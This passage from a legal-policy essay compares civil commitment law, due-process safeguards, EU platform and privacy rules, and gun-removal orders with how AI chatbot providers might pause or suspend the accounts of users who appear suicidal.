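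Courts also consider the kind of harm. They agree that serious physical injury counts and that behaviour does not count merely because it irritates, frightens or embarrasses other people, but they disagree about emotional harm. By this measure, even if spending five hours every evening with an AI companion is bad for the woman, it is far from the kind of harm that commitment law is meant to prevent.

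Courts are less precise about how likely the harm must be. They use phrases such as "substantial risk" and "high probability" and generally avoid numbers, so it is hard to say whether a one-in-twenty chance of suicide would be enough. They are somewhat more exact about time. In Massachusetts, harm is "imminent" if there is a substantial risk that it will happen within days or weeks rather than months (*In the Matter of a Minor*, 2020). A provider that suspends an account because the user seems likely to get worse over the next year would fail that test.

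Recent conduct is evidence of danger rather than part of its definition. *Lessard* required it because a judge can check whether someone recently bought a rope more easily than a prediction based on a diagnosis. Threats count as well as acts under the ruling, so words alone can be enough. This matters for chatbots because nearly all the evidence is words. But a man who writes "I want to die" twice in one evening is expressing a wish, and whether he is also making a threat depends on what else he says about a plan, a time and a method.

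Under *Lessard*, even a suicide attempt did not justify commitment unless the person was still in immediate danger at the time of the hearing.

### Grave disability

Some people are in danger without intending any harm. A man with severe psychosis may stop eating, or sleep outdoors in January because he believes his flat is poisoned. Most US states let a court commit him as *gravely disabled*, which generally means that his illness leaves him unable to meet basic needs such as food, clothing and shelter. The Supreme Court allowed for such cases in a footnote to *O'Connor*, noting that a person can be dangerous to himself if he is "helpless to avoid the hazards of freedom" even with help from willing family or friends.

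The grave disability standard could easily expand to cover anyone who needs treatment. Johnston describes how two state supreme courts tried to prevent this. Alaska's statute covered people whose condition would cause them severe distress and make them less able to function independently. The court thought this too broad and limited it to people who could not live safely outside a controlled environment. Washington's court required recent, tangible evidence that the person was failing to meet essential needs, and a high probability of serious physical harm in the near future. Both courts worried that judges would impose majority tastes on people who simply lived oddly.

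A user who neglects his friends and sleeps badly because he talks to a chatbot all night is not gravely disabled in this sense. A man who stops taking insulin because a chatbot agreed it was poison comes much closer, since he could die within days and may not understand why.

### Proving that nothing milder would work

After *Lake*, lawyers still argued about who must prove that no milder measure exists. Religious delusions led Sergio F., a man in Alaska, to walk naked beside a public road in winter. A court committed him for 30 days and then extended the order to 90. The state argued that hospital was the least restrictive option because he was gravely disabled and his plan for outpatient treatment looked inadequate. Edwards reports in *Matter of Sergio F* that the Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2023 and cancelled the order. The state had to prove that no milder treatment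 was available, and the trial court had not tried to find out whether any was.

Showing that a patient is in danger doesn't show that a particular measure is necessary. Rejecting the patient's own proposal doesn't show this either, because there may be other options he hasn't thought of.

The requirement doesn't always keep people out of hospital. Another 2023 case involved a woman with schizophrenia who had deteriorated after stopping her medication. According to Stenquist (2024), in *Matter of Tonja P*, the same court ruled that commitment is proper when a judge finds it to be the least restrictive option. For a medication order, the court also considered side effects, whether she could decide for herself, and whether she had left an advance directive. But in the Alaska Supreme Court's *In the Matter of the Necessity of the Hospitalization of Declan P*, a man with bipolar disorder won his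 appeal because a less restrictive option had been feasible.

In *Commonwealth v. A.Z.*, a 2024 Massachusetts case, a court clinician doubted that a woman charged with making a bomb threat could work rationally with her lawyer. The defense offered an outpatient evaluation by its own clinician, but the judge sent her to a psychiatric hospital for twenty days solely for assessment. *Involuntary Commitment for a Competency to Stand Trial Evaluation*, a case report in a psychiatry journal, explains why the state's highest court reversed him. The prosecution had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that hospitalisation was the least restrictive way to complete the evaluation, and nobody had asked the court clinician whether it was. The judge did not have to find that she was dangerous, because the legislature had left danger out of that provision.

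The prosecution could have met its burden by showing, for example, that A.Z. had missed earlier court dates or mental health appointments. The judge would then have had to say what evidence he relied on. This qualifies the argument from Mill's bridge. Stopping someone briefly to learn whether he understands the danger may be justified, but it is unnecessary if asking him would reveal as much.

### Connecting the condition to the harm

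Someone can have a mental disorder and face a serious danger without one causing the other. Massachusetts lets courts commit people for addiction treatment if their substance use disorder makes serious harm likely and no milder alternative is available. *Involuntary Commitment of Juveniles with Substance Use Disorders* (2025) describes how the state's highest court considered the cases of two teenagers in 2024 whose mothers had asked for them to be committed.

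E.S. had used fentanyl three times in a month, had been hospitalized twice for suicidal thoughts, and had run away for four days when her parents and school confronted her. J.P. smoked marijuana, drank heavily, and had once driven while high, but he still went to school and had no history of self-harm. The court clinician thought that both had a substance use disorder but that neither met the standard for harm. The trial judges committed them anyway. In J.P.'s case, the judge treated the disorder itself as proof that harm was likely.

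The court in *In the Matter of J.P.* upheld E.S.'s commitment but overturned J.P.'s. A judge needed at least some clinical evidence for the diagnosis but could assess the danger and the alternatives without such evidence, so E.S. lost despite the clinician's opinion. J.P.'s case lacked a causal link between his marijuana use and any serious harm. The court repeated an earlier warning that "rebellious or difficult teenage misbehavior" is not enough for commitment.

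The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) overturned the commitment of a man known as R.B. because of the same defect. No evidence showed that his alleged disorder made harm likely, even though the only witness, a social worker, had recommended commitment and nobody disputed her testimony. The Boston Bar Association's *Involuntary Commitment* argues that courts often commit people because of mental illness alone, without looking for a link between the illness and likely harm.

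A chatbot provider also needs some reason to think that a conversation is adding to the danger before cutting it off, because doing so changes only the conversation. A hospital, by contrast, can keep a patient away from the means of suicide whatever caused his despair.

### European and British criteria

European human rights law puts more weight on the disorder and less on danger. In 1968, a Dutch mayor ordered Frits Winterwerp's emergency detention in a psychiatric hospital. His wife then asked for a longer order, and courts renewed it year after year without hearing him. In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights set three conditions for detaining someone as a person of "unsound mind". Except in an emergency, objective medical evidence must show a true mental disorder. The disorder must be of a kind or degree that warrants compulsory confinement. The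 detention may last only as long as the disorder does. The Court found that Winterwerp's detention met these conditions, but that the Netherlands had wrongly denied him a proper court review.

The Court also said that a state may not detain someone just because his views or behaviour depart from society's norms. But *Winterwerp* doesn't require danger. In *Hutchison Reid v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the Court accepted that confinement may be necessary because a person needs treatment, a ground that *Lessard* had rejected, as well as because he might harm himself or others. However, in *Witold Litwa v. Poland* (2000), about a man whom police had taken to a sobering-up centre, the Court held that a state must consider less severe measures and find them insufficient before it detains someone.

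England and Wales are moving towards a test based more on danger. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors and a social worker or similar professional can have someone detained for assessment if the disorder warrants it and the person ought to be detained for their own health or safety, or to protect others. The Mental Health Act 2025 amends this test to require that serious harm to someone's health or safety be possible. The professionals must consider the nature, degree and likelihood of the harm and how soon it would occur, which are nearly the same elements that American courts use. Longer detention for treatment also requires a reasonable prospect that the treatment will help, and autism or a learning disability alone will no longer be sufficient grounds for it.

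A few parts of the Act took effect soon after it became law in October 2025, but these criteria did not. The 1983 criteria continue to apply until ministers bring the new ones into force by regulation. The government expects the whole reform to take about ten years. Neither set of criteria requires a finding that the patient lacks capacity.

### Capacity instead of danger

Capacity is central to the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers decisions about money, care and medical treatment in England and Wales. The Act presumes that everyone aged sixteen or over can decide for themselves. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make the decision, for example because they cannot understand the information or communicate a choice. Before concluding that someone lacks capacity, others must give them all practicable help to decide.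 An unwise decision is not enough to prove incapacity. If the person does lack capacity, whoever decides for them must act in their best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

A case from 1994 shows how a test of this kind can protect someone with a serious mental illness. C was a 68-year-old patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, who had paranoid schizophrenia and believed that he had had an international career in medicine. He developed gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon thought he would probably die without an amputation, but C refused it. The judge found that C understood the information, believed it and could weigh it, despite his delusions. The judge ordered the hospital not to amputate without C's written consent, and C survived with his leg.

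Yet the hospital could treat C's schizophrenia without his consent under mental health law, whether or not he had capacity. In 2006, the New Zealand lawyer John Dawson and the psychiatrist George Szmukler proposed replacing the two systems with a single law based on incapacity, whatever its cause. A person with diabetes and a person with depression would then have the same right to refuse treatment. Northern Ireland passed a similar law in 2016 but has brought only parts of it into force.

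A capacity test avoids some of the guesswork in predicting danger, because the assessor judges how someone reasons today rather than what he will do next week. Its weak point is the requirement that the person be able to weigh information. Someone with severe depression may understand that most people recover, yet feel that recovery has nothing to do with him. Assessors might disagree about whether this is a failure to weigh the information or a different view of what matters. Treating every wish to die as a failure to weigh repeats the circular reasoning that Feinberg criticised, but never doing so may let someone die whose judgment would have recovered in a fortnight.

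No one can assess a person's capacity without asking about the decision itself. A keyword filter that detects a mention of suicide cannot determine whether the user is able to weigh what he would lose.

### The challenge from disability rights

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, challenges both kinds of test. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must provide the support they need to exercise it. Article 14 says that "the existence of a disability shall in no case justify a deprivation of liberty". The United Kingdom has ratified the convention. The United States signed it in 2009 but has not ratified it.

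The UN committee that monitors the convention interprets these articles strictly. In a 2014 general comment on Article 12, it told states to replace decisions made on someone's behalf with supported decision-making, in which other people help but the person decides. It also rejected capacity tests like the British one, arguing that in practice assessors apply them mainly to disabled people, and that the tests rest on the assumption that an outsider can accurately judge the inner workings of a human mind. In guidelines on Article 14 the next year, it opposed detaining people because of an actual or perceived impairment, even when the law also requires that they be dangerous. It reasoned that a state is still using disability as a ground if it detains a dangerous person with schizophrenia but not an equally dangerous person without it.

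Other human rights bodies have not followed the committee. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a separate treaty on civil and political rights, accepted in 2014 that states may detain someone with a mental disability as a last resort to prevent serious harm. In *Rooman v. Belgium* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights noted the strict view but kept to its own case law.

The psychologist Melvyn Freeman and colleagues objected in 2015 that an absolute ban could harm the people it was meant to protect. They were thinking of patients too ill to make a decision even with support. The disability committee's answer is to follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, perhaps from an advance directive or from people who know them well. This is a better guide than a doctor's idea of their best interests, but someone else still has to do the interpreting. If what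 a manic patient says now contradicts what they wrote last year, the interpreter decides which to follow.

Szmukler has defended a law that doesn't mention disability and applies one test of decision-making to everyone, whether their impairment comes from schizophrenia, a head injury or alcohol. This addresses the complaint about singling out a diagnosis, but not the committee's objection to testing capacity. The discrimination argument is a strong reason for AI providers to avoid a rule that restricts anyone who mentions bipolar disorder. A rule based on an immediate plan to die is easier to defend, because it applies to users with and without a diagnosis.

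### The recent widening of American law

While the disability committee was calling for an end to involuntary commitment, some American states were expanding it. In 2022, New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, told police and outreach workers to take people for psychiatric evaluation if they appeared mentally ill and unable to meet basic needs, even without a recent dangerous act. In 2025, New York State added inability to meet needs for food, shelter or medical care to its commitment standard. California broadened its definition of grave disability in 2023 to include people who cannot keep themselves safe or get necessary medical care, and added severe substance use disorder as a cause. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order encouraging states to use commitment for homeless people with mental illness and telling the attorney general to seek to reverse court rulings that impeded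 this policy.

States have also extended compulsory treatment outside hospital. Johnston counts 23 states with *preventive outpatient commitment* in November 2024, 15 of which had passed or expanded their laws since 2019. Under these laws, a court orders someone with a history of refusing treatment to follow a treatment plan, usually including medication, while living at home. The aim is to step in before the person becomes dangerous.

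Supporters argue that under the dangerousness criterion, families watch someone deteriorate for months while doctors tell them to call back when he threatens somebody. *The Pendulum Swings* reports that the United States closed 84% of its state hospital beds between 1970 and 2018 without building adequate community care to replace them. Many people with severe mental illness now move between emergency rooms, jail and the street. Adams called helping them a moral obligation, and some bioethicists agreed that it is dangerous to value autonomy so highly while offering so little support.

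Critics reply that the obstacle was a shortage of treatment, not the law. California's state auditor examined the state's commitment law in 2020 and found no evidence for expanding its criteria. Patients committed under the law waited an average of 345 days for a state hospital bed. Critics argue that if a state detains more people without adding beds and housing, most of them will soon be back in the same situation. Controlled studies can test how far compulsion itself improves outcomes.

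The wording of a statute probably explains only part of how often a state detains people. Among 25 states with usable data from 2011 to 2018, emergency detentions ranged from 29 per 100,000 people in Connecticut to 966 in Florida. Differences in policing, hospital capacity and record-keeping may matter at least as much as the legal definition of danger.

Johnston objects to preventive outpatient orders on constitutional grounds. The people they cover pose no immediate danger and can typically make rational decisions about treatment, so neither of the state's traditional powers easily applies to them. She concludes that only five of the 23 states include most or all of the requirements that the Constitution probably imposes. New York's highest court upheld that state's law in 2004, but Johnston thinks the decision was poorly reasoned.

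Supporters often defend outpatient orders as less restrictive than hospital. That is true for a patient who would otherwise be on a ward, but someone who does not qualify for commitment would be living at home without an order, so the order reduces his freedom. AI companies could make the same mistake with mild restrictions. A compulsory check-in is less restrictive for a user who would otherwise lose his account, but it adds a restriction for the thousands of others whom the company would have left alone.

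## Legal safeguards: notice, proof, review and appeal

Even a strict test for detention fails to protect people if those applying it have the facts wrong. The US Constitution requires more checking in some cases than in others, and American courts usually decide how much using a method the Supreme Court set out in a dispute over disability benefits.

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a bad back. In 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him in a letter that he seemed to have recovered. It gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence to show he was disabled. The government stopped paying him after July. He could have asked for reconsideration and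 then a hearing, but he sued instead, arguing that the hearing had to come before the payments stopped.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–2. It said that courts should generally weigh three things:

- what the person stands to lose, including how long they would wrongly go without it;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
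- what the extra safeguard would cost the government in money and effort.

The Court thought a hearing before payments stopped would add little. Disability decisions rested mainly on written medical reports, which Eldridge's representative could inspect and answer in writing. The payments did not depend on financial need, so most recipients would have something else to live on, and anyone who won later would get back pay. If payments continued until the hearing, nearly everyone would ask for one.

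Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court had reached the opposite result for people on welfare, holding that they must get a hearing before their payments stopped. New York City gave recipients seven days' notice with reasons and let them send a written statement to a senior official, but they couldn't appear in person or question witnesses until after the city had stopped their money. A family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it waited for a hearing, and looking for food would leave it little energy to fight the decision. Welfare cases also often depended on whom to believe. Many recipients could not write well, and the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against them was poorly suited to present their side.

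The hearing in *Goldberg* could be less formal than a trial, but recipients needed notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and question witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely only on the evidence at the hearing, and explain the result.

A later hearing is much more acceptable if winning it makes up for the loss. Back pay can replace a missed benefit cheque, although it may come too late. Justice Brennan noted in his dissent in *Mathews* that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture and the whole family was sleeping in one bed. The majority accepted some cases like this because it judged the procedure by how it worked for most people. A provider that reasons the same way would consider what the average user loses with an account, and might overlook someone whose only confidant is the chatbot.

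Waiting for a hearing would defeat the purpose of pausing the conversation with the man who has written twice that he wants to die. But the urgency justifies only the pause, because once the conversation is paused, the provider has time to hear from him before it closes his account. If he does get to answer, *Goldberg* suggests that the method should suit someone in his condition. A blank web form that asks for a reasoned appeal is hardest for the most distressed users.

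### How much proof

Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely in 1975, after police arrested him for allegedly threatening her. Texas hospitals had already held him temporarily seven times and indefinitely three times. Addington admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous. He argued that the state had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, but the Texas Supreme Court held that the state only had to show its case was more likely true than not.

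In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence for indefinite civil commitment, a standard between the ordinary civil and criminal ones. The Court reasoned that a standard of proof divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides. Two companies arguing over money can share that risk about equally. A person facing indefinite commitment has far more to lose than the state does, so the state should bear more of the risk.

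The Court gave several reasons for not requiring the criminal standard of proof. Psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove danger beyond reasonable doubt. Releasing a seriously ill person may also harm them, whereas a guilty defendant only gains from an acquittal. And if a court commits the wrong person, doctors, relatives and friends will keep seeing the patient and can get the mistake corrected.

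*Addington* sets a minimum, and some states go further. Massachusetts requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, according to the Boston Bar Association, and appoints a lawyer and pays for an independent medical examiner. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a law review article, argues that the Supreme Court should have chosen the criminal standard for everyone. It is hard to know how much difference this would make in practice. The Court conceded that no study had directly tested whether jurors understand the standards differently, though it thought a higher standard would at least impress on them how serious the decision was.

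The argument that others will notice a mistake is weak for chatbots, because a provider learns nothing more about a user after terminating the account, whereas hospital staff see their patients every day. Providers therefore have reason to require stronger evidence for a termination than for a pause.

### Notice, reasons and an independent decision

Jones, a Nebraska prisoner serving three to nine years for robbery, set fire to his mattress in solitary confinement in 1975 and burned himself severely. Officials later moved him to a secure mental hospital because a doctor or psychologist had found that he was mentally ill and could not get proper treatment in prison. Nebraska argued that, given this finding, he was entitled to no further procedure.

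In *Vitek v. Jones* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that transferring Jones, a prisoner, to a mental hospital took away more of his freedom. The hospital subjected him to compulsory behaviour modification, and the state had labelled him mentally ill, which carries a stigma. Before transferring a prisoner in this way, the state had to give him written notice and a hearing before an independent decision-maker, who had to set out the evidence and reasons in writing. The decision-maker could work for the prison or hospital.

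The justices disagreed about whether the state had to provide a lawyer. Four would have required one for any prisoner who could not afford one, because someone who may be mentally ill is especially likely to need help using his rights. Justice Powell, whose vote decided the point, thought a qualified and independent helper was enough, even if not a lawyer. Rogers notes that the Court has never ruled on whether the Constitution guarantees a lawyer to people facing ordinary civil commitment, though many states provide one.

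These safeguards depend on each other. Notice lets a person respond to the actual concern instead of guessing at it. Written reasons let a reviewer check the decision later, but they are of little use if the reviewer also made the decision. An internal risk label closely resembles the stigma in *Vitek* and may affect how a provider treats a user long after it has restored the account.

Someone whose freedom is conditional also has a right to procedure before losing it. In *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), the US Supreme Court considered parolees, whom the state may send back to prison if they break the terms of their release. The police may arrest a parolee first, but a hearing must follow reasonably soon. The parolee must receive the evidence against him and be allowed to present his own, and the panel must be "neutral and detached", though its members need not be judges. A provider's terms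 of service also make an account conditional, and the reasoning in *Morrissey* suggests that this alone is not a reason to deny the user a hearing.

In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), the US Supreme Court asked for less formality when parents sought hospital treatment for their children. It accepted that a parent's decision carried enough risk of error to require a neutral fact-finder, but a doctor on the hospital's staff could fill that role if free to make an independent judgment. The inquiry had to include an interview with the child and draw on all available sources, such as parents, schools and social agencies. The doctor also had to have the authority to refuse the admission, and a similarly independent procedure had to check periodically whether the child still needed to be there.

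The majority doubted that a courtroom would do better than clinicians. It cited studies in which commitment hearings averaged four to nine minutes, and noted that hospital psychiatrists already spent less than half their time on direct patient care. These figures support the use of clinicians, but the hearing times also show how easily a formal hearing can become perfunctory.

A provider could meet part of the *Parham* standard with a clinician on its own staff. The clinician would need the power to restore an account over the legal department's objections, and would have to talk to the user as well as read the chat log. Even then, the case for relying on an in-house clinician would be weaker than it is for a hospital, because *Parham* relied heavily on the assumption that parents act in their children's best interests, and nobody can assume this about a company facing a lawsuit.

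### When nobody tests the evidence

F.A. had lived in Massachusetts mental health facilities since 1999, when a court found him not guilty of a sexual offense because of mental illness. From 2013, judges ordered each year that he could not leave the hospital grounds. He opposed the order in 2020, and the state's own psychiatrist testified that it was "really not needed". Even without it, the hospital would not consider F.A. for trips for another year or so, and staff would accompany him one-to-one on any trip. His own expert agreed that he should stay in hospital but did not need the order.

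The judge imposed the restriction anyway, because she thought that without it the hospital might let F.A. out unsupervised. She relied on "substantial evidence", a weaker standard than clear and convincing evidence, and took eleven months to give written reasons. In 2021, another judge renewed the restriction, even though both experts had said a year earlier that F.A. did not need it. The judge held no evidentiary hearing, so F.A. had no chance to test whether anything had changed.

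A lower appeals court cancelled the 2021 order because of the missing hearing. In *In the Matter of F.A.* (2024), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court cancelled the 2020 order as well. The judge who issued it had held a hearing, but had used too low a standard of proof and had not asked whether the hospital's own rules would be enough. The evidence for keeping F.A. in hospital also did not automatically justify confining him to its grounds. *Due Process Protections in Involuntary Commitments* (2025), a case note in a journal of psychiatry and law, warns against presuming that a restriction remains necessary when patients change.

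An annual renewal can look like a review even if no one takes new evidence. The same would be true if an AI provider extended a suspension every month by rereading the same two messages.

### Emergency holds

An emergency hold comes before any hearing, so the main safeguard is a short time limit. In the United States, the limit is usually 72 hours. In England, police may take a person in a mental health crisis to a safe place and hold them there for up to 24 hours, which a doctor can extend by 12. A fixed limit forces somebody to decide, as long as it runs from the moment the person loses their freedom.

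In Alaska, the 72 hours allowed for an evaluation begin only when the patient reaches a facility that can carry one out. Tavis J. had been in a local hospital since a cardiac arrest in March 2023. Staff thought he was psychotic, and on March 27 they asked a court to send him for evaluation. The order required the state to move him right away, but the evaluation facilities were full. Two weeks later, he was fourth on a waiting list. A judge ordered his release, but he remained in the hospital for unclear reasons, and staff filed a new petition two days later. He reached an evaluation facility on April 21. By then, a state coordinator had filed 16 status reports, nearly all about the lack of room.

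The Alaska Supreme Court held in *In the Matter of the Necessity for the Hospitalization of Tavis J.* (2025) that Tavis J.'s second detention violated his rights. The only purpose of holding him at that stage was to get him to an evaluation quickly, and a nine-day wait, so soon after the first two weeks, was not reasonably related to that purpose. The state argued that he needed care in any case and that the shortage was beyond its control. The court answered that a short-term order based on little evidence could not justify a long detention for broader reasons.

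Massachusetts has a similar gap. A psychiatric facility may hold someone for three business days to evaluate them, but the Boston Bar Association reports that no limit applies to the wait in an emergency department beforehand. A person who enters a facility on the Friday before a holiday weekend can wait nearly two weeks to see a judge.

AI companies could easily repeat this mistake. If a provider promises to review a suspended account within 72 hours of a reviewer opening the case, a backlog could keep the user out for a month. If the provider instead counted the 72 hours from the suspension, and restored access automatically when nobody had decided in time, the company would bear the consequences of delay.

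### Periodic review

In 1968, an English court sent a man known as X to Broadmoor for a violent attack on a workmate. The Home Secretary released him on conditions in 1971. Three years later, his wife told his probation officer that he was still deluded and threatening. The Home Secretary returned him to Broadmoor the same day, without having him medically examined or checking her account.

X's lawyers tried to find out why he had been recalled, but the Home Office told them only that his condition was "giving cause for concern". A court refused to release him. Eighteen months after his recall, a tribunal concluded that he could leave under certain conditions, but it could only advise the Home Secretary, who waited for suitable arrangements. X left the hospital in February 1976.

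In *X v. the United Kingdom* (1981), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the sudden recall as an emergency measure. It still found a violation because X, who died in 1979, had been unable to get a court to promptly examine whether his illness still justified detention and to release him if it did not. The British government then changed its mental health bill to correct this, according to the Committee of Ministers' *Resolution DH (83) 2* (1983).

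The United Kingdom lost again in *Hutchison Reid v. the United Kingdom* (2003), because the patient had to prove that he no longer met the grounds for detention, when the authorities should have had to prove that he still did, and because the review took too long. The burden of proof matters for account restrictions too, because a user would find it nearly impossible to prove that he is no longer at risk, especially if he has lost the account in which he might have shown it.

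The Mental Health Act 2025 will make reviews in England and Wales more frequent. At present, detention for treatment lasts up to six months before the first renewal. The Act shortens this to three months, followed by renewals for three months, six months and then a year at a time. Patients can apply to a tribunal once in each period, so they will be able to apply sooner and more often in the first year. People held for assessment, which lasts up to 28 days, will have 21 days to apply instead of 14.

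Many patients never apply to the tribunal, so hospital managers must refer them. Managers must currently do this after six months and then at least every three years. The Act shortens these periods to three months and then every twelve months. Like the Act's new criteria for detention, these changes will not take effect until ministers bring them into force.

### What European law asks of online services

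The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on companies that carry or store other people's content, contains a modest version of these safeguards. Under Article 17, a hosting service that suspends an account must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons by the time the suspension begins. The service must say how long the suspension lasts, which facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which law or contract term applies, and how the user can challenge the decision.

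Article 20 requires online platforms to offer a free complaint system for at least six months after such a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and a platform may not decide them by automated means alone. If the user still disagrees, Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing for this. The body normally has 90 days to decide, but the platform doesn't have to follow its decision.

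Courts have enforced the duty to give reasons. In 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that X, formerly Twitter, had breached Article 17 by giving a Dutch researcher, Danny Mekić, only vague explanations for hiding his account from search results. Its software had hidden the account after he posted a link to a news article.

Article 17 requires a statement of reasons when a company imposes a restriction because content is illegal or breaks its terms. If a provider treats the man's messages as a breach of its self-harm policy, it probably owes him one. If it pauses his conversation purely for his own safety, without accusing him of breaking a rule, it may not, which would leave him with less legal protection than a user accused of a breach.

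The Act has no category for AI chatbots, so coverage depends on what a product does. A chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok on X, is covered by the network's duties to assess and reduce risks. A companion service where users publish characters for others to talk to probably counts as an online platform, at least for that feature. A private conversation with ChatGPT or Claude is harder to classify. The company stores the user's messages, so it may be a hosting service subject to Article 17, but it doesn't spread them to the public, as the online platforms covered by Articles 20 and 21 do.

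ChatGPT could also come under the Act through its search feature. OpenAI reported that the feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025, and the European Commission can designate a search engine as "very large" once it has 45 million. Designation would require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to society, but it wouldn't by itself give a user who loses an account the complaint rights in Articles 20 and 21.

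The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to chatbots whether or not they count as platforms. Article 9 forbids companies from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies. A label marking a user as suicidal is almost certainly health data, because the EU's highest court also counts information that reveals a person's health indirectly. The provider can ask for explicit consent, but accepting general terms of service doesn't count. It can also process the data to protect someone's life, but only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. When Facebook introduced software in 2017 to find posts by suicidal users, it left out the EU because of privacy rules there.

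Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the company also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

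A twenty-minute pause probably doesn't affect anyone significantly enough to fall under Article 22, but an automatic suspension might, particularly if the user depends on the account for work. Adding human review at the end of the process doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had shut drivers out of their accounts by automated decision, because its staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making it easier for companies to justify automated decisions under a contract, but it left the stricter rule for health data unchanged.

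### How often complaints succeed

According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and the platforms reversed nearly 30% of them. Outside dispute bodies side with users more often. In the first half of 2025, they handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

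A reversal rate of a third or a half on appeal doesn't mean that platforms get that share of all their decisions wrong. The lawyers in *Mathews* argued over the same issue. Hearings reversed 58.6% of the disability decisions that people took that far, but the reversal rate was 12.2% across all denials, and 3.3% without the cases that the agency had already corrected at the quicker reconsideration stage. The Court was wary of all these numbers, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at any point, so a reversal didn't always mean that the first decision had been unreasonable.

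Platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, and users challenge only a small fraction of them. Those who do are probably more likely to have a good case. Most of the decisions concern posts or adverts, where a reviewer can look at the same material again. But when a provider reviews a suicidal user's suspension, the user's condition may have changed, so restoring the account a week later doesn't prove that the suspension was wrong when it was imposed. A low number of complaints would be even weaker evidence that a provider's restrictions are accurate, since the users it was most worried about may be the least likely to complain.

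## Legal rules that remove access to one thing: guns, campuses, gambling and the internet

Legal rules that remove access to one thing are a closer comparison for losing a chatbot account than hospital detention is, because the user keeps his home, his job and his phone. American courts take away guns, universities send suicidal students home, betting companies close accounts, and an English court has limited what two vulnerable adults could do online.

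### Guns

More than twenty US states let a court take guns from someone who is dangerous with them, usually through an *extreme risk protection order*. The police or a close relative typically ask a judge for the order. The judge can generally grant it without a criminal charge or a psychiatric diagnosis, so these orders largely avoid the complaint that commitment law singles out people with mental illness.

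BWJP's *ERPO State Statutes* (2024), a guide from an American organisation that works on domestic violence, lists the tests for California's three kinds of order removing access to guns. A temporary emergency order requires reasonable cause to believe that the person is an immediate danger to themselves or someone else. A judge can also issue an order without hearing from the person if there is a substantial likelihood of significant danger in the near future. The full order, which can last up to five years, requires notice, a hearing, and clear and convincing evidence. All three orders also require that milder measures be inadequate or inappropriate.

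A person often learns about a temporary order only when the police bring it to him. The notice prescribed by the Washington State Legislature requires him to hand over his guns and any concealed pistol licence immediately. It also gives the date of the full hearing and warns that the court may make a one-year order if he doesn't come. The temporary order ends at that hearing unless the court reissues it. In Delaware, an order made without the person present usually lasts 15 days and never more than 45, according to a table of state laws from the gun-control group Giffords (2025). *Colorado 2019 HB1177 Introduced* (Colorado General Assembly, 2019) required a second hearing within 14 days and a court-appointed lawyer for the person losing the guns.

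Under the Rhode Island statute in WomensLaw's *Hearings on petition*, the judge must find a significant danger that the person will cause imminent injury "by having" a firearm, so the danger must come from the gun. Courts look for a similar causal link in commitment cases. A provider that borrowed the test would have to show that the chatbot itself was putting the user in danger.

States differ on how a gun-removal order ends. Rhode Island's lasts one year, and the court may then renew it. Someone who wants his guns back sooner can ask once during the year, but he must prove by clear and convincing evidence that he is not dangerous, according to WomensLaw's *Termination*. Connecticut's order has no end date. After 180 days, the gun owner can ask the court to lift it, and the state must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that he is still a risk.

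Connecticut's rule is better for a person who applies to have the restriction lifted, because the burden of proof favours them, but Rhode Island's automatic end date also helps a person who does nothing. An automatic end date would probably help a suspended chatbot user in despair more than a favourable burden of proof.

Renewal can be difficult or almost automatic. In Oregon, according to WomensLaw's *Renewal of extreme risk protection order*, whoever wants to extend the order must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the risk continues. In Washington, the person asking needs to show only that the risk more likely than not continues. If nobody objects, the court there can renew the order based on that person's written reasons. Unopposed renewal has the same weakness as the yearly renewal of F.A.'s hospital restriction, because nobody has to test whether anything has changed.

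Suppose the man who wrote twice that he wants to die keeps a pistol by his bed. In many states, his sister could ask a court to order it removed. He would lose only the pistol and could still use the chatbot. There is some evidence that such orders prevent suicides.

Gun owners get a court hearing partly because the US Constitution protects their right to own guns. An AI provider owes its users no such hearing, but it could still require stronger proof for longer restrictions, as the gun laws do.

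### Campuses

A private university sending a suicidal student home is the closest legal model for an AI provider suspending a suicidal user. The university excludes an adult for her own safety, under rules it wrote, without asking a judge. The student usually loses more than the user would, since her room, her classes and most of her friends may be on campus.

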